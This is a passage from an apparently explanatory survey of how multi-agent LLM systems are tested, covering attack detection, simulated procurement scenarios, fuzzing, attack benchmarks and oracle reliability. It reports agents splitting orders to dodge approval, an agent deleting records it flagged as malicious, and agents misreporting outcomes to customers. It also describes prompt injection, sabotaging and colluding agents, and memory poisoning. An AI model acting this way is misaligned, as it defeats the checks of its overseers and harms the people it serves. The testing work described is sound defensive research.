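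A 5% false-alarm rate may still be too high for everyday use. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, 100,000 runs contain 100 attacks, of which CASPIAN would detect about 79. It would also raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate in each framework is based on only about eight false alarms in 169 harmless scenarios.

After an alarm, CASPIAN identifies which agents played each of three roles in the cascade. The table shows how often these identifications were correct for successful attacks in three frameworks and two benchmarks.

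| Role | How CASPIAN chooses the agent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Most outgoing influence when the watch began | 73–86% |
| Amplifier | Most outgoing influence relative to incoming | 69–81% |
| Bridge | High incoming and outgoing influence | 65–73% |
| All three | | 33–51% |

An operator could reasonably inspect the suggested origin first but shouldn't automatically shut down all three agents, because at least one is misidentified in about half to two-thirds of cascades. Bridges are the hardest to identify, since a busy hub also receives and sends a lot in normal operation.

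CASPIAN's estimates of influence are also only predictive, so they don't show that one agent caused another's behaviour. If two connected agents read the same false document one after the other, the first agent's activity may help predict the second's even if the first agent's messages had no effect. Yu and colleagues measured the largest losses of accuracy in this situation.

The monitor needs detailed traces from all four channels, which commercial agent products may not provide. Venkatesh and colleagues tested only known types of attack and left attackers who adapt to evade the monitor for future work. They also didn't test accidental errors such as the misread currency in the pump example. That error passes through only two routine-looking messages, so it might never produce the surge of influence that CASPIAN is designed to detect.

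## Simulating and searching scenarios with several agents

A group of agents can fail without any injected fault. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a retail company with two agents. One has to keep products in stock, and the other to limit the cash tied up in unsold goods. The first agent orders more, so the second delays those orders and then requires the finance chief to approve anything above $10,000. The first agent responds by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts, although every tool works and each agent meets its own target.

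A tester who corrupts one message at a time would probably never find this failure. Finding it requires a multi-agent scenario, which gives the agents goals and enough time to react to one another.

### The parts of a scenario

Suppose a company wants to test a procurement team before connecting it to a real supplier. This invented scenario has nine parts:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Roles | A purchasing agent and a budget agent work for the company, and a sales agent works for the supplier |
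| Goals | The purchasing agent has to get four pumps this week, the budget agent has to keep spending below $40,000, and the sales agent has to earn as much as it can |
| Tools | A quote tool, an ordering tool, an approval tool and a tool that reads the budget |
| Permissions | The purchasing agent's prompt allows orders of up to $10,000, and the budget agent can approve larger ones |
| Shared state | A database of the budget and all orders, which the sales agent can't read |
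| Simulated user | A model that plays the employee who needs the pumps and answers questions about them |
| Disturbance | The budget agent approves four pumps at $9,000 each, then the supplier raises the price to $11,000 |
| Stopping rule | The team completes or abandons the purchase, or the agents have sent 40 messages |
| Oracle | Code that compares the orders in the database with the company's rules |

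The price rise takes the cost of four pumps from $36,000 to $44,000, which is over the budget. The purchasing agent could ask for a new decision, get approval for three pumps at $33,000, or report that it can't buy four. The oracle should accept any of these responses, but fail a run in which the agent uses the old approval to order four pumps at the new price.

The purchasing agent could also avoid the budget agent from the start by placing four separate orders, each for one $9,000 pump. Each order is within the limit, so the oracle has to add up all the orders for the same request.

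If the simulated employee volunteers the budget or corrects the agents' mistakes, the team will look better than it is. A run that reaches 40 messages may be an endless loop or just a slow negotiation, so the tester should count such runs separately. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that every agent can look harmless on its own while the group is heading for a failure, so the harness should record each agent's messages, memory, tool use and execution.

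Reid and colleagues also advise testers to simulate the company's controls, such as access limits, and to configure the agents exactly as the company will deploy them. If the wording of a prompt changes, the tester is effectively testing a different agent.

### Changing one factor at a time

If the procurement team fails, the tester still has to find out why. Testers usually repeat the scenario with one change and compare the failure rates.

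| Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The price stays at $9,000 | How often does the team fail without a disturbance? |
| The price rises before the approval | Is the problem the higher price or the outdated approval? |
| The ordering tool enforces the $10,000 limit | Does the team keep to the limit only if software enforces it? |
| The budget agent runs on another model | Do the two agents overlook the rise because they share a weakness? |
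| The sales agent mentions the rise in the middle of a long message | Does the purchasing agent miss it there more often? |
| The sales agent falsely claims that the budget agent has agreed | Does the purchasing agent check the claim with the budget agent? |

Suppose the team overspends in 12 of 40 runs when the price rises after the approval, but in only 1 of 40 when it rises before it. The outdated approval is then the likely cause.

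Changing one factor at a time misses failures that need two changes, such as a budget agent that overlooks a price rise only when it runs on a weaker model and the sales agent's message is long. Six factors that can each be on or off have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but six well-chosen combinations cover every pair of settings for any two factors. This takes no more versions than changing one factor at a time, but makes a failure harder to trace to its cause.

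### Six failure modes to look for

Reid and colleagues wrote their guidance at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. They describe six failure modes of multi-agent systems and suggest ways to test for each. The procurement examples below are invented.

| Failure mode | In the procurement team | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | The budget agent misreads a chart, and the others plan around its figure | Insert one misread figure and add up what it costs |
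| Communication failure | "Approved" refers to the pumps for one agent and to the price for the other | Vary the wording and length of messages, and count how often agents ask for clarification |
| Monoculture collapse | Both company agents run on the same model and overlook the same hidden fee | Give all agents the same cases and measure how similar their answers are |
| Conformity bias | The budget agent drops a correct objection because the others disagree | Vary how many agents support a wrong answer |
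| Deficient theory of mind (a poor grasp of what others know or will do) | The purchasing agent assumes that the budget agent already knows about the price rise | Have each agent predict what the others will do, then compare |
| Mixed motives | The purchasing agent splits its orders to avoid approval | Simulate several months and compare the agents' targets with the company's profit |

The list is useful for choosing disturbances and oracles, but it doesn't show how common each failure is. Reid and colleagues illustrate the six modes with invented cases and acknowledge that they had little data on failures in real deployments. They also assume that one organisation controls all the agents. A procurement team doesn't control the supplier's sales agent, so it has to add tests for an agent that may be dishonest.

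Their guidance moves from simulation to observation in four stages:

1. Simplified simulations give first clues about how the agents interact.
2. An isolated test environment adds realistic tools and constraints.
3. A small pilot uses the real environment, with extra controls and more human supervision.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones.

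At each stage, testers compare their observations with the earlier results and investigate any disagreement before going further. These observations include logs of actions and messages, the agents' stored plans, and measures of task progress. A pilot can still hide problems if its extra supervisors catch mistakes that nobody would notice after full deployment.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate p by a safety factor n to estimate the failure rate in deployment. If 2% of simulated purchases fail and n is 5, the estimate is 10%. The tester has to choose n by judgement, and the formula doesn't help when the simulation produced no failures, because the estimate is then zero for any n.

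### Emulated tools and real ones

A procurement scenario needs an ordering tool that doesn't buy real pumps. One solution is to have a language model simulate the tools, an approach that goes back to ToolEmu, the set of agent tests whose coverage Feng and colleagues measured. The model reads a tool's description and the agent's call, then writes a plausible reply. The tester therefore doesn't need working tools, and can ask the model to simulate rare situations, such as a supplier going bankrupt halfway through an order.

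The drawback is that the emulator, being a model, may contradict itself. It might confirm an order for four pumps and later report that the company bought three. The tester then can't easily tell whether the agents or the emulator made the mistake. An oracle that inspects the final state is also weaker, because the only record of that state is text a model wrote.

A working copy of the ordering system avoids these problems. Its database keeps exact records, and its tools reject the same calls as the originals. But it takes longer to build, covers only the tools that have been copied, and may not produce unusual events on its own. It also has to resemble the company's own system, and Reid and colleagues warn that a detailed simulation can look realistic in general but still be hard to match to a particular deployment.

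For the procurement team, it would probably work best to combine ordinary code that handles money, stock and permissions with a model that plays the employee and the supplier. A tester could also search widely with emulated tools, then repeat the interesting failures in the working copy.

### Having a model write the scenarios

Writing scenarios by hand is slow. In *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations*, Mehrabi, Kumarage and colleagues (2025) use a language model that writes the scenarios and learns from the results. They use the term kaleidoscopic teaming for tests that evaluate an agent's stated thoughts, actions and interactions with other agents, as well as its final answer.

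Their simulation contains 100 agents of eight types, such as finance, health and food agents, with 32 tools between them. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The software picks one or more agents at random.
2. A model called the kaleidoscope writes a challenging scenario that suits those agents and their tools. The agents may have to cooperate or compete.
3. Another model decides whose turn it is and assigns each agent a belief or an emotion. It ends the scenario after ten interactions at the latest.
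4. Several judge models read the whole trace and score each agent from −2 to 2. The worst score counts, and a negative score means unsafe behaviour.
5. A further model summarises each agent's weaknesses for the kaleidoscope to use in later rounds.

The kaleidoscope wrote scenarios under three strategies. It was given either no earlier scenarios, a list of all past scenarios and their scores, or separate lists of the scenarios that had and had not exposed unsafe behaviour. Every experiment ran for 100 rounds. The table gives the range across the three strategies.

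| Model under test | Unsafe scenarios, written by Nova Lite | Unsafe scenarios, written by DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10–16% | 7–11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70–82% | 27–66% |
| Nova Pro | 24–33% | 50–70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67–74% | 87–96% |

The models' safety ranking changed with the model that wrote the scenarios, according to Mehrabi and colleagues' figures, although they report that it stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was always the safest, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse than Nova Pro on scenarios written by Nova Lite and somewhat better than it on those written by DeepSeek R1. A score from generated scenarios therefore depends on the generator as well as on the agents. All four models are now old.

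Strategies that learned from earlier rounds produced a higher share of unsafe scenarios than the strategy that saw no history in 12 of the 16 comparisons. But Nova Lite's scenarios also became more alike, with average textual similarity rising from about 0.60 to between 0.72 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the higher success rate may come from repeating a theme that had already worked. DeepSeek R1's scenarios were more varied, with similarities of 0.31 to 0.40.

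In every experiment, scenarios with several agents were more likely to be unsafe than those with one. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that agents may behave less safely when they interact. However, a scenario counted as unsafe if at least one agent got a negative score, so more agents meant more chances to fail. If each agent misbehaves independently in 20% of scenarios, at least one of three agents will misbehave in 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of them. To show that interaction itself makes agents less safe, a tester would have to compare the rate of unsafe behavior per agent.

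One of the researchers checked the judges on 156 agents in 50 scenarios and agreed with 90.7% of their decisions. The judges' use of the agents' thoughts adds another uncertainty, because an agent may write down a dishonest plan and not carry it out, or misbehave without mentioning a plan. Reid and colleagues caution that stated reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Reporting unsafe thoughts and unsafe actions separately would be more informative.

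### Measuring coverage for a group of agents

Coverage can give a generator a record of what it hasn't tried, which learning from past failures does not provide. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies coverage-guided fuzzing to applications in which several agents work together.

The running example is an application in which four agents make short videos. A script writer starts, a voice actor and a graphic designer work from the script, and a director assembles the video and ends the run. The developer used a setting that prevents any agent from speaking twice in a row. After making the video, the director needed another turn to end the run but couldn't take it, so the application looped.

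#### How FLARE works out what should happen

FLARE first has a language model read the application's code, prompts and configuration, along with the rules of its framework. The model then writes a specification of the order in which agents depend on one another, the condition for ending a run, each agent's task, and the correct use of each tool. For the video application, the specification requires the director to wait for both the images and the sound, make the video, and then end the run.

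A model also lists the behaviours that could occur, which gives FLARE two measures of coverage:

behaviour coverage = behaviours observed ÷ behaviours listed

path coverage = valid orders of agents observed ÷ valid orders listed

The video application has one valid path if the developer fixes the order of the agents, and two if the agents choose the next speaker freely, because the voice actor and the designer can swap places. A language model matches each run's log to the listed behaviours and paths. It counts runs with small differences, such as two consecutive messages from one agent, as following the same path.

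The list of behaviours includes an agent's normal tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: producing nothing for three turns, continuing after the work is finished, and drifting away from the assigned task. An application without faults might never misbehave in these ways, so 100% behaviour coverage isn't always possible or desirable.

#### How FLARE generates and judges runs

Each test input has three parts: a task for the agents, their model settings, and their starting order. A model writes the initial tasks. FLARE then mutates only the settings and the order, because a changed task could make the specification wrong. It might give one agent a different model, raise the temperature (the randomness of the model's output), or both. It changes the order only if the application lets agents speak freely. When a run increases either kind of coverage, FLARE becomes more likely to reuse that input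 and that kind of mutation.

A failure that occurs after FLARE replaces an agent's model may not occur with the model the developer uses. The developer has to repeat the run with the original settings before treating the failure as a bug.

FLARE checks for failures with two further model roles. One compares the log with the specification, and the other reviews its findings until they agree or reach a limit. They look for four kinds of failure:

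- An agent produces the wrong result, exceeds its role or refuses its task.
- An agent uses the wrong tool or gives it unsuitable arguments.
- The agents act in an order that breaks their dependencies.
- The run continues after its ending condition, or stops before it.

The log includes a flag for a timeout or a repeating conversation to detect infinite loops. The specification helps distinguish a loop from a task that needs many turns.

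The log contains only excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of each agent's messages. This makes long runs easier to judge, but the judging models could miss an error, such as the price increase, if it appeared in the omitted text.

#### What FLARE found

Hui and colleagues tested 16 small open-source applications built with AutoGen, each with 80 to 550 lines of code. They compared FLARE with three other fuzzers. LLM-Fuzzer rewrites user requests, while PythonFuzz and Frelatage mainly look for crashes in ordinary Python programs.

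| Failure | FLARE | LLM-Fuzzer | Frelatage | PythonFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing work by an agent | 25 | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Wrong use of a tool | 16 | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Failure to end correctly | 11 | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Agents in the wrong order | 4 | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
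| Crash | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In one case, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome used data for Milan. In another, an agent wrote a script that needed a nonexistent software package, and the application crashed without trying an alternative.

The comparison shows that a crash oracle misses most failures in these applications. It is weaker evidence that FLARE's search is better, because the other fuzzers could not recognise the first four kinds of failure and may have triggered some without reporting them. The loop in the video application follows from its configuration, so even an ordinary run might reveal it if somebody checked whether the run ended. A fairer test would apply FLARE's oracles to LLM-Fuzzer's runs.

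The coverage figures support the same conclusion. FLARE covered 96.9% of the valid paths, compared with 87.4% for the best alternative, but its lead on the listed behaviours was much smaller, at about 91% to 90%. FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both covered every normal behaviour in all 16 applications, which Hui and colleagues attribute to the applications' simple design. Guidance by coverage might matter more in a larger system with many valid paths.

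FLARE's results also depended on the model it used. With Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1, the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67, although path coverage fell to 90.6%. Hui and colleagues attribute the increase to Gemini's better understanding of the logs, but Gemini might also have raised more false alarms. When they checked the specifications by hand, 61 of the 64 parts were correct for GPT-4.1 and 63 for Gemini. They don't give an error rate for the failures, so the increase is hard to interpret.

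### Hostile inputs and compromised agents

FLARE looks for ordinary mistakes, while other researchers have built fixed sets of scenarios in which an attacker influences the user's request, the environment or one of the agents.

#### TAMAS

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 hostile cases and 100 harmless tasks for teams of four agents in news, education, finance, healthcare and law. Each of the six attack types has ten cases per field. The researchers ran them with ten models in three AutoGen arrangements: a central coordinator, a fixed order of speakers, and a swarm in which each agent chooses the next. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over the ten models.

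| Attack | Coordinator | Fixed order | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Request that falsely claims authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Hostile instruction in outside content, such as a tool's reply | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent that sabotages the work | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents that contradict each other on purpose | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Agents that secretly cooperate | 4% | 13% | 3% |

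No arrangement was safest against every attack. The coordinator helped most against hostile outside content, but it gave no protection against an instruction in the user's own request. The figures for secret cooperation are low partly because Kavathekar and colleagues counted an attack as a failure when only one of the two hostile agents completed its part, which happened in several runs.

Attacks can also fail without the agents refusing. With the coordinator, hostile outside content succeeded against GPT-4o in 8% of cases, the team refused in 2%, and the remaining 90% were categorized as failed attempts. The scoring has no obvious category for agents that ignore the hostile text, so some of the 90% may be harmless. In another case, an agent identified a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them.

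Kavathekar and colleagues also report higher safety scores for the agent framework CrewAI than for AutoGen. In the coordinator arrangement, this difference depends on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which refused far more often in CrewAI. Across the seven models that ran in both frameworks, the average score was 37.1 for CrewAI and 31.1 for AutoGen, but without Llama-3.1-8B the averages are 30.5 and 30.9. In the fixed-order arrangement, CrewAI scores higher even without that model.

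#### ACIArena

*ACIArena* (An, Li et al., 2026) studies attacks in which one compromised agent passes hostile instructions to others. Its 1,356 cases combine 28 attacks with tasks in maths, programming, science and medicine. The attacker can alter an agent's inputs, its role description or the messages between agents, and aims to redirect the system, disrupt its work or extract private information. The researchers chose tasks that are hard to complete without cooperation, because otherwise one uncompromised agent could do all the work and hide the effect of the attack.

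To measure how far an attack travels, they give more weight to agents that are further from the final answer:

PVI = Σᵢ (Lᵢ ÷ ΣⱼLⱼ) × ASRᵢ

PVI stands for propagation vulnerability index. Lᵢ is the number of steps from agent i to the final answer, and ASRᵢ is the success rate of an attack that starts at that agent. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time from an agent one step away and 20% of the time from an agent three steps away. The index is ¼ × 0.6 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.30. Swapping the two success rates raises the index to 0.50, because the attack now works better from further away.

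In one experiment, the researchers kept the links between agents the same and changed only the agents' roles. An attack that nearly always succeeded with one set of roles was largely ineffective with another. This may help explain why the fault-injection studies disagreed about which arrangement is safest. Testers therefore can't assume that a team of procurement agents is safe because another team with a coordinator passed.

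An and colleagues also found that defences developed in simplified systems often failed in the six multi-agent systems they tested, and that narrow defences could create new weaknesses. They designed their own defence to keep the information needed for the task instead of identifying suspicious messages.

#### AgentLAB

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 644 test cases in 28 environments for attacks that develop over many turns. Its five attack types include gradually shifting an agent's objective, planting false information in its memory, and combining tool calls that are harmless one by one. In its tests, agents remained highly vulnerable, and defences designed for a single turn didn't reliably stop longer attacks. A procurement scenario that ends after one order would miss a supplier that behaves honestly for ten orders and then exploits the trust it has gained.

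### What each kind of scenario misses

The order-splitting failure is a useful test of the three approaches, because nobody intends any harm and every single action is allowed.

A scripted scenario finds a failure spread across several orders only if the author thought of that failure or happened to write an oracle that adds up related orders. Scripts are good for comparing two versions of a team because the situation stays the same. But a developer can repair the exact cases in a fixed set without repairing the underlying weakness. TAMAS has ten cases for each combination of attack and field, too few to represent the many ways of wording a hostile request.

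A generator might produce a conflict between the purchasing and budget agents without help, but whether it counts as a failure depends on the judges. Judges looking for unsafe behaviour could give a good score to a polite team that breaks its spending rules. A generator can also concentrate on the themes that produce the worst scores, as Nova Lite seems to have done, and miss ordinary errors such as a misread currency. Attacks will also be missing if the generating model refuses to write hostile scenarios, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the *VIPER-MCP* tests.

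Coverage-guided search is better at reaching unusual sequences of agents, but order splitting can follow a normal path in which the purchasing agent gets a quote, places an order and reports back. A tester could reach 100% path coverage without trying four orders of $9,000. The same path may be safe at one price and unsafe at another, so coverage would also have to track values such as the total spent on a request. If the model that reads the code leaves the approval rule out of the specification, neither the coverage nor the oracle will reveal the gap.

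Length is a problem for all three. The kaleidoscopic scenarios stop after ten interactions, but Reid and colleagues warn that some behaviour appears only once agents have had time to adapt to each other. In their retail example, the agents started splitting orders only after several rounds of delays and new rules, so a simulation that stopped after the first purchase would show two agents doing their jobs well.

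## What a test result can and cannot show

Suppose a tester feeds the purchasing agent a wrong price, and the oracle reports that the agent ordered pumps the company can't afford. This result doesn't show that the wrong price caused the agent to overspend. The agent may never have read the price, or might have overspent without it, or the oracle may have misjudged the run. Even if the price was the cause, one failed run is little evidence of how often the failure happens.

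### Whether the fault reached the agent

Injecting an error into a tool call tests an agent only if the call is executed. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, replaced one argument of an agent's first tool call with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as Manchester instead of London. In an earlier analysis of this experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to reject 95% of the injected errors, but only because it had executed no tool in 165 of 175 runs. It usually wrote a tool call and a made-up final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call.

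Testers have to count the runs in which an injected fault took effect, and leave the others out of any claim about how agents respond to it. They should also check the injector. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) did this by replaying every recorded tool call in 10,881 traces, and all the calls gave the recorded results.

### What the agent had seen by then

Even when a fault reaches the agent, the test result may not support the claim a tester wants to make. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused claims: that the agent adopted a false statement, and that it did so despite having seen evidence against the statement.

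In one example, an airline agent asks a tool to change a reservation. The injector blocks the change but lets the tool report success. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it has accepted the false report. It has ignored evidence only if, between the blocked change and its reply to the customer, it looked up the reservation and received the unchanged record.

Let T_E be the step by which the agent has received enough evidence to refute the false statement, and T_S the step at which it first uses the affected fact in a message or a call. Each run then falls into one of three groups:

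- early evidence: T_E < T_S
- late evidence: T_S < T_E < ∞
- no evidence: T_E = ∞

Evidence counts only if its source is at least as authoritative as the false statement's, it concerns the same item and request, and the injection hasn't altered it. It must also be enough to refute the statement, given what the agent can know. For instance, a list of a product's valid options can't refute a wrong option in an order until the agent knows which product was ordered.

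He and colleagues used simulated airline and retail customer service tasks. They prepared 30 cases for each of four faults, and accepted a case only if they could show that an agent could get the evidence in time. An agent received a fault only in tasks it had first solved without one. Five models made 1,191 runs with faults, and the fault took effect in all but two. The table covers the first run of each case with each model.

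| Fault | Where the evidence is | Early evidence | False statement adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | In the same reply | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | In the same reply | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | In the product record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| Change blocked but reported as successful | In the reservation, if the agent reads it again | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

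(For the third fault, the last column leaves out control cases.)

The first row is the clearest evidence that agents overlook contradictions, because the same reply included the outbound flight's date, which showed that the return date was wrong. The last row is easier to misread, because only 17 of the 101 runs in which the agent adopted the false success message had early evidence against it. In 27, the evidence came too late, and in 57 it never came. Most of these agents failed to check the reservation, which needs a different remedy from disbelieving what the reservation showed.

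Agents with early evidence adopted the false success message in 17 of 57 runs, and the others did so in all 84. The agents themselves chose whether to check, so this doesn't prove that checking prevents the mistake, and He and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. Checking also varied greatly by model. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30.

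A small change to the interface can also have a large effect. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and adopted the false message in all 115, up from 76.

Whether a test counts an agent as recovered depends on when the tester checks. In 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, the agent no longer endorsed the false message at the end. An oracle that checks only the last message would pass those runs, although the agent had already misinformed the customer. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided an error, later corrected its statement, and repaired the consequences. For example, a purchasing agent that admits its mistake after sending the order has corrected its statement but has neither avoided the error nor repaired the consequences.

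### How many runs a tester needs

If a failure occurs in a share p of independent runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure with a 1% rate, 100 runs give only a 63% chance of seeing it. To reach 95%, n has to satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

and the tester needs 299 runs.

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
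|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same calculation, a system that passes all 100 runs could still have a failure rate of about 3%. This is the upper limit at the 95% confidence level, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 for p. For n runs without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n. After a simulation with no failures, a tester can apply Reid and colleagues' safety factor to this limit to get a cautious figure.

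When failures occur, the estimated failure rate is still rough. If a procurement team overspends in 12 of 40 runs, the observed rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 45%.

These figures assume independent runs drawn from the tasks the tester cares about. Suppose 1% of requests always fail and the other 99% never do. Repeating one randomly chosen request 299 times has only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, whereas testing 299 different randomly chosen requests has a 95% chance. If the failure instead depends on the model's random choices, repeating one request can reveal it. Testers usually don't know in advance which kind of failure they are looking for, so they need many tasks and some repetitions of each.

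### How much agents vary between runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks and ran each task ten times per model. The tools always returned the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Average similarity between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for the sequence of tools called and 0.69 for the arguments. The final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so an oracle that expects the same text as an earlier run would constantly raise false alarms.

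Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict which tasks failed. That is plausible for search terms and email wording, but the study checked only key arguments, often against loose patterns. Changing the quantity in a pump order from 50 to 500 would itself be a failure.

Agents got 90.2% of runs right where their tool sequences were most consistent and 61.2% elsewhere. A second study, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), found a similar link between consistency and success in 8,000 runs but warns that task difficulty confounds it. Hard tasks can make agents both less consistent and less accurate, so forcing an agent to repeat the same steps might not make it more reliable.

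Yagubyan's study used old models, all run at a temperature of 1.0. A lower temperature reduces variation but may not remove it. Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice on the same tasks at temperature 0, and about 15% of the verdicts changed. Fuzzing results also vary between runs, and repeated runs of ToFu found partly different sets of bugs.

### Comparing runs with and without the fault

To find out whether a run would have failed anyway, a tester can run each task once with the fault and once without it. Both runs in a pair involve the same task and model, so an unusually hard task can't distort the comparison. These are the results for Gurram's 1,085 pairs, which cover seven models:

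| | Right with the fault | Wrong with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without the fault** | 230 | 286 |
| **Wrong without the fault** | 47 | 522 |

With the fault, 808 runs ended wrong. In 522 of those pairs, however, the agent also failed without the fault. In the other 286, only the run with the fault failed, but chance probably accounts for some of these, since 47 pairs changed in the opposite direction. The estimated effect is

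(286 − 47) ÷ 1,085 = 22.0 percentage points

with a 95% confidence interval from 18.4 to 25.5. If the fault had no effect, the 333 pairs that changed should split about evenly. McNemar's test, the usual test for such pairs, gives a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁴³ for a split at least as uneven as 286 to 47.

The loss measure that Zhou and colleagues use would give 286 ÷ 516 = 55% here. It measures something different, how many successful runs became failures, and it includes some runs that would have failed on a second attempt even without a fault. A tester can estimate the share of such runs by also pairing clean runs with other clean runs.

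The average also hides differences between runs. In the 376 pairs where the run with the fault executed at least one call and had no calls fail validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This increase is closer to the effect of a wrong argument that passes validation, but Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the injection, so the comparison no longer cleanly isolates the fault's effect.

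Gurram withdrew an older figure from this work, a probability of about 0.62 that an error propagates, after finding that the scoring code didn't measure propagation. Readers may still come across the figure.

### Who decides that a run failed

The oracle can be a check of the data a run leaves behind (a state check), fixed code applied to the trace or the answer (a rule), or a language model that reads the trace or the answer and gives a verdict (a model judge).

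Gurram scored the same runs in several ways. The main oracle is a validator that uses no language model and combines a state check with rules. It checks whether the agent called the right tools, whether the executed arguments matched the request, whether the right data changed, and whether the values in the answer came from the correct replies. The last check is necessary for requests that change no data, such as a question about the weather. The paired results above come from this validator.

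| Oracle | Effect of the fault on the error rate | Accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | +22.0 points | 5.6% |
| Majority of three model judges | +2.5 points | 29.4% |
| Word-matching rule | −3.2 points | 63.4% |

The fault slightly raised agents' scores under the word-matching rule. This rule compares the answer with a stored reference text, but the references only describe the task, for example "Weather analysis for Mumbai". An answer with an invented temperature passes if it mentions Mumbai. The model judges had the same references, so the table doesn't show how they would do if given the correct temperature. The wording of the judges' prompts also matters, and agreement with human labels ranged from poor to fairly good across 17 combinations of judge and prompt.

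Gurram measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each label 80% of runs as failures and agree on 90% of all runs. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.69. The 17 combinations scored between 0.21 and 0.72.

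High agreement between labellers doesn't make their labels correct. Three people labelled 100 runs with a multi-rater kappa of 0.88, but they too had only the descriptive references. The validator disagreed with their majority on 18 of the 85 runs it could check. Gurram compared these 18 with the tools' actual replies, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the people in none. The other two were unclear. Only one person judged these cases. Gurram had also developed the validator partly on the same data, so it may be less accurate on new tasks.

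State checks can also be wrong. In Gurram's benchmark, the stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 34 data-changing tools from four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. One faulty tool can top up a suspended phone line. The benchmark's evaluator rewards this and fails a repaired version of the tool.

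An imperfect judge usually makes a fault look less harmful. Let s be the share of failed runs that the judge flags and r the share of successful runs that it passes. If both are the same with and without the fault, then

measured effect = (s + r − 1) × true effect

If a judge correctly classifies 80% of runs that show the behavior being tested and 80% of runs that don't, a true effect of 22 percentage points would be measured as about 13. A tester can correct for this by using a hand-checked sample to estimate the judge's accuracy on each kind of run.

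The correction fails if the fault changes the judge's accuracy, and He and colleagues found that it can. They gave a model judge the traces, a description of the fault and the evidence against it. The judge wrongly reported that the agent had adopted the false statement in 5 of 32 clean runs, and in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had received the statement but not adopted it. The judge seems to have treated the presence of a fault as proof that the agent relied on it. Testers should therefore measure a judge's errors separately in runs with and without faults.

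A state check is the obvious choice for a pump order. Model judges are more useful for open-ended work that code can't check, but their verdicts can be wrong, so a tester has to verify a sample of them. In ToolFuzz, for example, 46% of the reports were false.

### Sorting failures with MAST

Once the oracle has marked a run as failed, the developer needs to know what went wrong. The best-known list of possible answers is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

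| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Specification issues | An agent disobeys its task, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent doesn't ask for clarification or ignores what another agent told it |
| Task verification | The reporting agent in the pump example checks the order against a wrong record |

MAST is based on traces from seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Six experts labelled the failures in traces, compared their labels and revised the definitions over several rounds, until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. The score shows that people who know the definitions well apply them consistently, though newcomers might agree less. MAST's developers also built a model judge to label traces on a larger scale, and their dataset now has more than 1,600 traces.

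The taxonomy is useful for counting failures of each kind. If most of an agent team's failures are ignored messages, the developer knows which interface to work on. But some failure modes, such as a lost conversation history, apply only to agents that share one process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that these don't arise when each agent keeps its own context, as a supplier's sales agent would. A label also identifies the kind of failure but not the step that caused it.

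### Finding the step that caused the failure

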